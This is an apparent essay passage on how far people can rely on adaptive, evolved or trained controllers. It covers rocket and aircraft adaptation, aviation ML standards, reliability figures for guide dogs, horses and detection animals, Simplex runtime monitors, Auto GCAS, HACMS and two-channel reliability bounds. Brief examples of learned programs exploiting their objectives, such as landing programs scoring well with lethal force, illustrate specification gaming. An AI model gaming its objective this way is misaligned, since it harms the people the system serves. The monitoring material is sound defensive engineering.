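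Adaptation clearly helped, especially when the simulated damage was severe. But the results are for the network with its weights fixed at their average values from one test manoeuvre, in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth increasingly fast. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre at −1.50, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the desired response more closely but had less protection against too much gain. Bosworth warns that further learning could eventually have made the controller shake the aircraft's structure.

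The cause resembles that of the problem with Thompson's evolved circuit, which adapted to one chip because it was tested on only one. The network learned to reduce its tracking error, but its objective did not include preserving a stability margin. Bosworth notes that it would respond to a shrinking margin only once oscillations began. The manoeuvre was artificial, but he thinks gusts or a sudden swerve to avoid a collision might have a similar effect.

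### A small correction on a large rocket

The Space Launch System, NASA's rocket for flights to the Moon, uses adaptation much more cautiously. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, name three rockets lost in the 1990s that similar adaptation might have saved. One was the Conestoga, lost in 1995 after engineers misjudged how fast its structure would vibrate. Its controller kept reacting to the vibration until it used up the fluid that moved the engine nozzles. The Space Launch System is also flexible and full of sloshing propellant. *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control* reports that its conventional controller met every stability requirement, but with little margin.

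The conventional controller still flies the rocket, and the adaptive part only multiplies its commands by a number *k*. In simplified form, *k* changes according to

(1/c) × dk/dt = U − D − (k − 1)

where *c* sets the speed of adaptation. *U* grows when the rocket responds differently from a reference model, and *D* grows when the commands contain rapid oscillations. If both are zero, *k* returns to 1 and the adaptive part has no effect. In the early design, *k* could not go below 0.5 or above 2.

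The term *D* comes from the X-15, but the Space Launch System's designers used it differently. The X-15's MH-96 controller kept raising its gain until it met an oscillation, so it was meant to always work at the edge of instability. The Space Launch System normally stays at *k* = 1, well away from that edge, and adapts noticeably only when something is wrong.

The limits also make the adaptive part easier to check. Rocket designers conventionally require a controller to remain stable if its gain halves or doubles, so any constant *k* between 0.5 and 2 should be safe. A changing *k* might still cause instability, so NASA assessed that separately. Lyapunov theory supports the terms that raise *k* and return it to 1. For *D*, the engineers had to use a method that approximates oscillations as simple waves, which is weaker than a proof. VanZwieten and colleagues say they departed from Lyapunov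 designs where these conflicted with the rocket's requirements.

NASA first tried the software on an F/A-18 fighter that imitated the rocket's slow responses, on more than 100 simulated ascents. The software then flew on the uncrewed Artemis I mission on 16 November 2022 and performed as intended. One successful launch within the expected conditions is weak evidence that the software can handle unexpected ones, which is its purpose. The fighter tests are more informative because they included deliberate faults.

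Four astronauts launched on the same type of rocket on 1 April 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Artemis II launch marks new era in lunar exploration*, 2026). There seems to be no public confirmation that the adaptive part was active. NASA had made it part of the rocket's standard control software, but the designers had kept the option of switching it off. An early version worked only until the solid boosters separated, which happened 2 minutes 9 seconds into the Artemis II flight (NASA, 2026). So short a period would leave little time for the kind of drift seen on the F-15.

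### What aviation standards allow

Civil aviation is more restrictive about machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for aircraft and air-traffic systems that use it. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft from August 2025 that covers only supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and only if learning stops before the system enters service.

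The draft also covers nothing above assurance level C. Aviation grades its systems from A to E by the worst effect a failure could have. Level A is for failures that could destroy the aircraft, and level B for those that could seriously injure or kill some of the people on board. Level C is for failures that noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, and that may injure people but are not expected to kill anyone. The standard would therefore not cover a neural network whose failure could by itself bring down an airliner, even if its weights never changed. Engineers can sometimes assign a component a lower level if an independent one protects against its failure, so a level C network might still contribute to a more critical function.

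The draft describes two difficulties with trained programs. People cannot directly understand how such a program works, and they cannot trace its parts back to individual requirements, as they can with ordinary code. Freezing the program solves neither problem, but it fits the draft's view that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A network like the one on the F-15 would not fit this scheme, because it could qualify before a manoeuvre and be a different program afterwards.

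The standard was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of its working group on artificial intelligence, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is due in June 2027.

European regulators are moving at a similar pace. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and has yet to respond to the comments it received. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026 the agency extended its separate concept paper to reinforcement learning and advanced automation. Engineers can train a program by reward in a simulator and freeze it before it is used in flight, so the extension does not necessarily mean learning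 in flight.

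## Animals in life-critical roles

The draft aviation standard has no place for a program that learns in flight, but the pilots of every airliner go on learning throughout their careers. Hillis compared evolved flight software to such a pilot. People also trust their lives to guide dogs, horses and dogs that search for bombs. As an argument, the comparison has three premises:

1. People rely on animals whose inner workings they cannot inspect.
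2. They are justified in doing so.
3. Evolved and trained machines resemble animals in the respects that justify this reliance.

If all three hold, people can also be justified in relying on machines that nobody can inspect.

The first premise is true. A vet can check a guide dog's eyes, but no brain examination will show whether the dog will stop at the next kerb. The other two premises need evidence, starting with how often working animals fail.

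### Guide dogs

The owner of a guide dog normally listens to the traffic and decides when to cross. Trainers teach the dog to disobey the command to cross if a car is coming, so an accident usually requires both to make a mistake. The owner still has to trust the dog a great deal. One owner quoted in Popular Science's *Robots can’t replace guide dogs* realised they had to "relinquish control" to the dog.

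That trust rests largely on strict selection. *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome* followed 1,401 dogs in the British Guide Dogs programme. Supervisors visited each puppy every month or two and filled in a questionnaire when it was 5, 8 and 12 months old. The dogs entered training at about 14 months. The charity withdrew dogs with unsuitable behaviour at 17 months on average, and successful dogs qualified at 22 months.

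Many dogs fail to qualify for working roles. In a sample of 261 described in *Concurrent and Predictive Criterion Validity of a Puppy Behaviour Questionnaire*, 171 qualified and 90 dropped out because of their behaviour. *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* estimates that 50 to 70 per cent of assistance dogs never complete professional training. Often nobody can tell that a dog is unsuitable until it is a year or two old, and according to Popular Science, training a guide dog can cost more than $50,000. *Rejections in an non-purpose bred assistance dog population* suggests that organisations with their own breeding programmes can reject more dogs because they have more puppies to choose from, so a high failure rate does not necessarily mean that the dogs are poor.

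Selection continues after the dogs start work. About 70 per cent of qualified British guide dogs reach retirement, typically after eight years, according to *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors*. The charity withdraws about 14 per cent early for health reasons and 16 per cent for behaviour. If a dog works two hours a day, or about 5,800 hours over eight years, that is roughly three withdrawals for behaviour per 100,000 working hours. This is not an accident rate, since withdrawing a dog may well prevent an accident. However, about one dog in six proved unsuitable after passing nearly two years of screening and training.

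Traffic accidents per hour of guiding would be a better measure of safety, but guide-dog organisations do not seem to publish such a rate. Even a perfect record could not show that the dogs were as reliable as aviation requires. If 5,000 dogs each worked two hours a day, they would need more than 800 years without a fatal mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of such mistakes was below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Blind people can still be right to rely on guide dogs, because the alternatives are a cane or another person's arm.

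### Horses

Researchers have better figures for riding. *Injuries and Overuse Injuries in Show Jumping* reports that German show jumpers suffered 3.7 injuries per 1,000 hours. It also cites a study that found a rate of 1.1 for professionals and 2.1 for amateurs. In another study it cites, riders with less than three years' experience had five times the injury risk of advanced riders and eight times that of professionals. Injuries became much less frequent after only 18 to 100 hours of riding.

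Deaths are far rarer than injuries. *Horse-riding hazards* (Franzén Lindgren, Hammarqvist and Ahl Hulme, 2023) puts the number of regular riders in Sweden at 500,000. Between 1997 and 2014, the country had an average of 1,756 acute injuries and three deaths a year related to horses. If each rider spent 100 hours a year on horseback, the death rate would be about six per 100 million hours, which is lower than the American road death rate per hour. If each rider spent only 50 hours, it would be about 12.

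On the same assumption, the Swedish injury rate is about a hundredth of the rate for German show jumpers. Jumping is more dangerous than ordinary riding, and the two studies probably also counted different kinds of injury. Other figures cannot be converted to hourly rates. *Look Before You Leap* reports that the doctor Bruce Paix counted 37 injured riders among 4,220 competitors in eventing, which includes jumping fixed obstacles across country. He concluded that eventing was more dangerous than motorcycle racing, but his rate is per competitor and does not account for riding time.

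All these figures are for horse and rider together, and they do not separate falls where the horse bolted from falls where the rider misjudged a jump. The large effect of experience suggests that the rider matters a great deal, but the horse is still a hazard. *Epidemiology of horse trauma* (Neville, Hicks and Neville, 2024) describes horses as "large, strong, temperamental, and unpredictable".

### Animals that search

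A useful measure of a search animal's reliability is how often it misses a target, much like the probability of failure on demand for a reactor's protection system. In 2011 Alan Poling and colleagues reported that trained pouched rats had searched 93,400 square metres of Mozambique for landmines. The rats found 41 mines and 54 other explosive devices, and people with metal detectors found no further mines there. By the rule of three, 41 mines found with no known miss supports a miss rate below about 7 per cent.

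The rats also gave about one false alarm for every 300 square metres, or roughly three for each device they found. Each false alarm requires a careful dig, which is worth doing to avoid missing a mine that can kill someone. Clearance teams usually reduce the risk further by having a second animal search the same ground.

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the US Coast Guard trained pigeons to look for people lost at sea. Three birds sat in a transparent chamber under a helicopter, each facing a different way, and pecked a key when they saw something red, orange or yellow in the water. In trials they spotted about 90 per cent of targets on the first pass, compared with 38 per cent for the human crew. They still missed about one target in ten, a much higher failure rate than the limit for the main software at Sizewell, which may fail on at most one demand in 1,000.

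Dogs that search for drugs and explosives are harder to assess because the result depends on both the dog and its handler. Lisa Lit, a researcher and former detection-dog handler, tested this with 18 certified teams from law-enforcement agencies (UC Davis, 2011). Each team searched four rooms of a church twice, for five minutes at a time. Lit told the handlers that each room might contain up to three of their target scents, and that red paper marked the scent's location in two rooms. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives. Two had hidden sausage and tennis balls to distract the dogs, and one of these also had the red paper.

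In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them wrong, or about 19 an hour if every search lasted the full five minutes. They reported more alerts at the places with red paper than at those with only sausage and tennis balls, so the handler's belief mattered more than the dog's interest. The average number of alerts did not differ between the rooms, although searches without any alert were more common in rooms without paper.

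Observers in Lit's experiment recorded only what the handlers reported, so it cannot show whether the dogs responded to unconscious cues or the handlers misread the dogs. In a follow-up, *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) filmed the dogs of 20 professional and 39 sport teams. Each team searched three areas. The first two contained one target each, and the last contained none. Half the handlers knew that there were two targets in total, but this made no difference to the number of false alerts. The result does not contradict Lit's, because her handlers had a false belief about a target's exact location, whereas these handlers knew only the correct total.

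DeChant and colleagues' results for ordinary performance are more troubling. The professional teams missed the target in 50 per cent of searches in the first area and 35 per cent in the second, and 40 per cent of the teams reported a target in the empty area. They spent about two minutes there on average, so this amounts to at least 11 false alerts per hour of searching.

Training can also leave many dogs with the same weakness. *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches* (Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of 54 certified explosives teams at three American sites. When the parcels were folded shut without tape, the teams found 70 per cent of the targets on the first day, but they found only 5 per cent when the parcels were sealed with tape. Many dogs pushed their noses against the top centre of the box, probably because boxes open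 there in training, but the scent of a sealed box escapes at the seams and corners.

The teams found 67 per cent of the targets in sealed parcels on the second day, so the dogs could learn the task quickly. In a separate trial with 13 teams, Bunker and colleagues raised detection from 27 to 61 per cent with a short training course. Dogs also learn particular smells rather narrowly. *Canine Olfaction* cites a study in which 87 per cent of dogs trained on potassium chlorate missed at least one of four explosive mixtures that contained it. Like Thompson's evolved circuit, these dogs did much worse when conditions differed from those of their training.

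### The one per cent rule for pilots

Aviation medicine has worked out more carefully how far people can rely on one particular animal, the airline pilot. Many authorities let a pilot fly in a two-pilot crew only if the risk of sudden medical incapacity is at most about 1 per cent a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the hourly risk is

0.01 / 8,760 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

This is more than 1,000 times the aviation figure for a catastrophic failure. The rule makes up the difference with two assumptions. Only about a tenth of flying time, mostly around take-off and landing, is so critical that a pilot's collapse could cause a crash. And when a pilot does collapse at such a moment, the other fails to take over safely only about once in 100 times. The risk of a crash is then

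1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁹ per hour

This is why an authority can restrict a pilot with a heart condition to two-pilot aircraft instead of ending that pilot's career.

The calculation holds only if the two pilots are rarely incapacitated at the same time, which is why some airlines serve them different meals. In 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure, which incapacitated both pilots, and the aircraft flew for hours until it ran out of fuel and crashed. The rule also covers only illness. Pilots' mistakes contribute to far more accidents than illness does, and two pilots can easily make the same mistake.

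If two copies of one program replaced the pilots, the copies would share every fault, so the factor of 0.01 would become 1. To achieve the same result, the program would have to fail one-hundredth as often as a pilot's health does.

The table compares the hourly rates with the aviation figure. The Swedish and guide-dog rates use the assumed hours given above.

| Event | Rate per hour | Multiple of 10⁻⁹ |
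|---|---|---|
| False alert in Lit's experiment | 19 | 19 billion |
| Injury to a German show jumper | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 million |
| Withdrawal of a working guide dog for behaviour | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 30,000 |
| Incapacity of an airline pilot at the 1 per cent limit | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,100 |
| Death related to horses in Sweden | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 60 |

These events differ too much in severity for the table to rank safety. But none of the rates is as low as 10⁻⁹, and pilots reach that level only when two fly together.

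### What justifies the reliance, and whether machines share it

People must therefore trust animals for reasons other than ultrareliability, and one reason is that trainers reject unfit animals. A nervous or easily distracted dog usually shows these traits before a blind person depends on it. Screening could work better for machines, because engineers can test far more candidates than any kennel and discard them without harming anyone. But a program may give no outward sign of a fault. KataGo's own estimates, for example, gave almost no warning of its losses to the ring attackers.

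Training also adds to what animals already do to protect themselves. A horse avoids galloping into trees without being taught, and a dog that keeps its owner away from cars is also avoiding them itself. The animal therefore avoids some dangers that its trainer never considered. A trained program has learned only what its data or score rewarded. Feldt's evolved landing programs got high scores for applying a force that would have killed the pilot. Animals lose this advantage in tasks they have no reason of their own to care about, such as detecting TNT.

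A good handler can correct an animal's mistakes, which works best when the handler has warning and time to act. A guide dog moves at walking pace, so its owner can feel it hesitate and stop. A frightened horse gives warning by tensing its body and pointing its ears forward. A machine can also have a human supervisor, but that person may have little time to act. The X-15 began to break up only 17 seconds after its controller started swinging the control surfaces from limit to limit.

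The handler must also judge independently of the animal to catch its mistakes. *You Are Not My Handler!* notes that dogs may trust human cues over their own noses. A bomb dog that follows its handler's expectations adds little to the handler's guess. A machine could do better here because engineers can keep the supervisor's opinion out of its inputs, though the supervisor may still misread its output.

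Many mistakes by working animals don't become disasters because the animals have limited strength and speed. A pouched rat is too light to set off a mine, and the Coast Guard's pigeons could only point the crew towards something in the water. Horses can do more harm. *Mid-Thoracic Spinal Injuries during Horse Racing* reports that a grown horse can weigh over 500 kilograms and a racehorse can reach 65 kilometres an hour. Even so, a 200-tonne airliner landing at 250 kilometres an hour has nearly 6,000 times as much kinetic energy, and may carry hundreds of people. Engineers can limit a machine's strength and speed for some jobs, but not for flying an airliner.

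People have also lived with dogs and horses for thousands of years, so a new rider can learn from others what frightens horses and how they behave when frightened. In *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach Us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024) argue that riders come to trust a horse when they can predict what it will do. They contrast this with general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, which are opaque and can perform inconsistently. They recommend systems that specialise in one field, which they think would behave more reliably. A rider has reason to stay alert on an unpredictable horse, whereas Kelly valued unpredictability in swarms.

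Animals and machines differ most in how their failures are distributed. Suppose each of 1,000 guide dogs has an independent 1 per cent chance of ignoring quiet electric cars. About ten dogs will have this fault, and the chance that 30 or more have it is less than one in a million. Now suppose 1,000 robot guides all run the same program, which has a 1 per cent chance of the same fault. The expected number of faulty guides is still ten, but either none or all 1,000 will be faulty.

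Identical copies are also easier to test and repair. If engineers run one copy of a fixed program for a million hours, the result applies to every other copy in the same conditions, and they can install a good repair on all of them overnight. Handlers who spend a thousand hours with one dog learn much less about the next. A manufacturer can therefore learn much more about a fleet of identical robots than a charity can about its dogs, but it also needs to learn more, because one undetected fault affects the whole fleet.

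Animals can also share faults. The explosives teams at all three sites had trouble with sealed parcels because similar training had taught the dogs similar habits. Breeding can have the same effect. The 1,401 British guide dogs had only 64 fathers, an average of about 22 dogs per father, so many could have inherited the same weakness. But a fault spread through training or breeding is unlikely to affect every animal in the same minute, the way a software fault can affect every copy of a program.

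### A horse as a model for controls

People who defend comparing automated systems to animals often use the comparison for a different purpose. Researchers at NASA and in Germany, for example, used it to look for a better way for people to control highly automated vehicles. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) begins with a cyclist who is late for an appointment and has to stop whenever he looks at his map. On a horse, he could read the map while riding, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself. He would still feel what the horse was doing through the saddle and reins, and he could take over by tightening the reins.

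In conventional aircraft automation, by contrast, either the pilot or the autopilot has control, and pilots often lose track of what the automation is doing. Flemisch and colleagues, who quote pilots asking "What is it doing now?", propose a control stick that pushes back, so that pilot and automation can both act on it and each can sense the other's input. With a "loose rein" the automation does most of the flying, and with a "tight rein" the pilot does.

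Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues developed the idea further in *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*. In an early study, volunteers used such a stick to keep a simulated vehicle at a suitable distance from another. Behind a curtain, a colleague of the researchers played the part of the automation, using a second stick linked to the volunteer's. This let the researchers learn what people expected from the vehicle before building it. They also imagined an aircraft that would detect when its pilot was incapacitated, declare an emergency and divert to a suitable airport, which might have helped the people on Payne Stewart's Learjet.

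These claims concern the interface between people and machines. They may well be right, since a pilot who can feel what the automation is about to do has a better chance of stopping it. But they do not imply that the automation will be reliable just because horses are. Flemisch and colleagues warn that riders must stay vigilant even on routine rides, and say they do not want a temperamental vehicle. They list software verification and validation among the technologies still to be developed.

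Goodrich and colleagues have the human pilot back up the automation because they consider its intelligence brittle. Their example is a sensor that detects an object but cannot distinguish an empty bag from a lump of concrete. Automation has improved greatly since then, but their design still depends on the pilot recognising a mistake in time to correct it, and would offer little protection when the pilot cannot.

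### Owners, makers and handlers

Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab uses animals to clarify who is responsible when a machine causes harm. In Science Friday's *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), she argues that people too readily compare robots with humans and then blame the robot. Some of the earliest known laws held people responsible when an ox unexpectedly gored someone. Medieval courts sometimes put animals on trial, with juries and defence lawyers, but this seems absurd today. Darling wants courts to look to the people who build and train a machine, though she accepts that animals and robots have very different abilities.

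In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) puts more of the responsibility on the person in the field. He proposes that soldiers and doctors who work with opaque AI systems see themselves as handlers instead of users. A handler doesn't need to know how a dog's brain works, but must know when the dog is likely to misbehave and is responsible for the decision to let it off the leash. Wood wants handlers to take part in a system's training, try to trick it into making mistakes, and stay involved when technicians repair it.

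Darling and Wood disagree about whether to blame the user when a system fails. Darling warns against blaming a driver whom the manufacturer told to watch the road at all times while the car did 99 per cent of the work. Holding the handler responsible, as Wood does, seems reasonable if the handler freely chose to use the system, knew its weaknesses and had time to intervene. Darling's answer is fairer if the system fails faster than anyone can react, or in a way that only its makers could have discovered. A clear rule about responsibility may encourage people to be careful, but it can't be used to predict how often the machine will fail.

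Wood argues that handlers would make AI systems safer to use, because familiarity gives them better instincts about when not to trust one. This is plausible for weaknesses that show up in training, but others may stay hidden, as they did in the Go experiments. Wood himself says that nobody who really knows a system will be sure how it will behave in a new environment.

Familiarity also lasts longer with a dog than with software. A police handler interviewed for *Insights from the field* said that a gun fires the same for anybody, but a dog does not work equally well for another handler. A fixed program is more like the gun, and a handler's experience with one copy applies to every other. But an update can change the program overnight, and the handler may have to learn it again.

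Wood recognises that a mistake in a networked AI system can spread to many weapons at once, and he concludes that such systems need much closer ties to their handlers than dogs do. He also assumes that any system in use is predictable enough for soldiers to control its effects. Familiarity alone can establish only a modest part of that predictability. After 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure in a system that does not change, a handler can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of dangerous failure is below about three per 1,000 hours.

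## Adaptive components behind simple verified safeguards

Familiarity helps people guess when an opaque system will go wrong, and engineers can also limit the damage when it does. They let a complex or trained component control the system and add a simple runtime monitor, which hands control to a fallback before the component can break a safety limit. The component may then be evolved, trained or adaptive in service, because engineers have to prove only the monitor and the fallback correct, and both can be small.

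### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, but nobody relies on it for safety. A safe controller is simple enough to analyse and can do little more than stop the machine or hold it steady. A monitor switches control between the two. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update software while it was running, and later used it with neural networks.

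Designers first work out when the safe controller can still succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at the moment. The safe set contains only those from which the system can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. A car moving toward a wall at 100 miles an hour from two feet away is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

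The safe set depends on the fallback. If the fallback is braking, a car travelling at speed *v* that slows at a rate *b* needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with *b* at 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. A wet road that halves *b* doubles this to 50 metres. A monitor that uses the dry-road value of *b* will switch to braking too late in the rain, even if its program contains no mistake.

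Few machines have such a convenient formula. For a pendulum balanced upside down, engineers can use Lyapunov's method to find tilts and speeds from which the safe controller is certain to bring it upright. The method finds only part of the true safe set, so it treats some safe states as unsafe. Reachability analysis instead calculates, during operation, which states the machine could reach next, but this can take more computing power than a small on-board processor has available.

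The switching rule has to allow for delay. Suppose the car's monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to act. In those 0.3 seconds, the untrusted controller might accelerate at the car's maximum, say 3 metres per second squared. The car would cover about 6 metres and then need 27 more to stop, so the monitor has to switch when the wall is 33 metres away instead of 25.

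This calculation depends only on how hard the car can accelerate, not on how the untrusted controller works. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers do not have to repeat the safety proof when they change that controller. A proof of this kind remains valid even if the controller keeps learning in service, whereas a driverless fleet has to start a new safety record with each software update.

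Returning control to the complex controller is also difficult. If the monitor does so as soon as the danger has passed, the complex controller may drive the machine straight back to the limit. Switching repeatedly between two controllers can also make a machine unstable, even if each is stable on its own. Designers can require the machine to be well inside the safe set before the monitor switches back.

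A cautious safe set also limits the complex controller more than necessary, because the monitor interrupts it in states from which the machine could still have recovered. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by giving a mobile robot several fallback controllers and calculating safe sets for its current situation. They report that the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

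### A ground-collision monitor in numbers

A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a tight turn, when blood drains from the brain. Suppose a monitor has to save the aircraft by rolling it upright and pulling out of the dive. At constant speed, the height lost in the pull is

h = (v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1))

where *v* is the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, γ the angle of the dive below the horizontal and *n* the strength of the pull in multiples of *g*. Doubling the speed quadruples the height needed.

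A fatal accident in Nevada in April 2018 provides realistic numbers. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, an F-16 pilot of the Thunderbirds display team lost consciousness during a descending half-loop. When he stopped moving the controls, the aircraft was about 3,510 feet above the ground, with its nose 68 degrees down, and descending at 642 feet per second. It hit the ground about six seconds later.

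The angle and rate of descent imply a speed of about 692 feet per second, so by the formula the aircraft would have lost about 2,160 feet in a 5-G pull. The Air Force's dive-recovery procedures rule out a safe recovery below 2,300 feet at that angle. The table uses the Air Force's figure with assumed values for the delay and the errors.

| Part of the trigger height | Feet |
|---|---|
| Lowest height for a safe recovery | 2,300 |
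| Half a second to detect the danger, move the controls and roll upright | 321 |
| Allowance for errors in the map and the measured height | 150 |
| Height at which the monitor must act | 2,771 |

The aircraft would have passed 2,771 feet about 1.2 seconds after the pilot's last deliberate input. He did not begin to pull back on the stick again until about a second before impact, roughly 400 feet above the ground. These numbers describe a hypothetical monitor, not the aircraft's actual equipment.

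With another 1,000 feet of margin, the monitor would have acted while the pilot was still in control, during a manoeuvre the team had flown in F-16s for 35 years. Pilots have a reason to switch off a monitor that interrupts planned manoeuvres.

### The record of Auto GCAS

The US Air Force has used a monitor like this since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond to a warning, the system rolls the aircraft upright, begins a 5-G climb and then returns control. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that took over at the wrong moment could itself cause a crash.

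In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 G. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over around the third call, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

That was the fourth confirmed save. The Air Force Research Laboratory later reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, the latest in July 2020, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The system is still in service, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that engineers are extending it.

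These saves show that the system works, but calculating its failure rate would also require knowing how often it failed to act when an aircraft needed saving. Flight tests give better evidence of that rate, with 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights and no failures. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below about one in 560, provided the tests resembled real emergencies. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable F-16 into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024).

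Hillis described a pilot as a program nobody understands. Auto GCAS protects against that program's failures, whatever the reason the pilot did not pull up. It is weaker evidence for formal proof, because Lockheed Martin describes its algorithms as complex and the public case for them rests mainly on flight tests.

### Keeping the untrusted part in its place

A monitor is unreliable if the component it watches can overwrite its memory or use up its processor time. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran their neural network under Linux and kept the monitor, the safe controller and the connections to the motors in a separate real-time system. A small program called a hypervisor divided the chip between the two systems. The monitor could treat a late answer from the network as a fault. In tests on a pendulum and a small wheeled rover, the safe controller handled the network's unsafe behaviour on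 both.

The American defence research agency DARPA tested such separation against deliberate attack in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. The programme used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer's software on the verified seL4 kernel and divided it into compartments, one of which ran unverified Linux with camera software.

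Kevin Hartnett described the 2015 trial in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016). Professional hackers had found the original helicopter easy to take over. The organisers gave them control of one compartment of the new version from the start, but after six weeks the hackers still could not break out of it and disrupt the flight software.

In February 2017, rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the helicopter's mission computer in flight. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, including developers of seL4, reported the flight in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018).

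The hackers' failure alone would be weak evidence of security, since new attackers kept finding weaknesses in Go-playing programs that had beaten earlier attackers. HACMS also had a proof that the kernel keeps the compartments apart. But this separation only prevents the compartments from interfering with each other. If the flight software used the camera to choose a landing place, the kernel would let a wrong result from the camera software through, because it would come over a permitted channel.

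### The two-channel argument

In 2012 Littlewood and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, worked out how much reliability engineers can claim for a complex component backed up by a simple one. Burns and Littlewood restate the argument in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* and extend it to systems that run continuously. For example, a reactor might have two shutdown channels, either of which is enough to shut it down. Channel A is complex and will probably fail eventually. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail.

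If both channels merely had low failure rates, engineers could not multiply those rates to get the probability that both fail together, because the channels may fail on the same demands, as separately written programs do.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the probability that B is imperfect instead of the probability that it fails:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

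The first step holds because a perfect channel never fails, so both channels can fail only if B is imperfect. The second holds because whether B is imperfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so an unusually difficult demand can make A more likely to fail without making B more likely to be imperfect.

If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is

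10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

This is safe because the calculation already allows for the greatest possible overlap between the failures. Suppose one of 1,000 versions of channel B is imperfect and, in the worst case, fails on every demand where A fails. Then 999 of the 1,000 systems never fail and the other fails on one demand in 10,000, so the average is one failure in 10 million demands.

For a controller that runs continuously, A's failure rate per hour replaces its probability of failure on demand. If a trained controller does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that its monitor and fallback are imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of the ultrareliable range. To reach aviation's 10⁻⁹ with the same safeguard, the controller could do something dangerous at most once in a million hours. This supports the warning by Hobbs and colleagues that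 a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the monitored component.

About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand for channel A, at 95 per cent confidence. Such testing cannot measure the probability that channel B is imperfect, which expresses the remaining doubt about B's proof, its specification and the model of its hardware. Putting the chance of an error in these at 1 in 1,000 is a strong claim, but it is much easier to defend than 1 in 10 million.

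Doubts about the two channels may also be linked. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that both teams misunderstood what the reactor needs. If they did, A fails on one demand in 100 and B has a one in ten chance of being imperfect. If they did not, both are perfect. On average, A still fails on one demand in 10,000 and B still has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. But the probability of A failing while B is imperfect is now

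0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵

which is a hundred times the simple product. The multiplication is valid when engineers know the two probabilities, but not necessarily when they multiply their best estimates.

Burns and Littlewood think the estimates can be independent when the only question is whether a program meets its deadlines. Engineers would measure how long channel A's programs take, and calculate an upper limit on the running time of channel B's programs from their code and a model of the processor. Burns and Littlewood assume the deadlines are right. If a deadline is too long for stable flight, both channels can meet it and the aircraft may still crash.

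### Minimising trust in learned components

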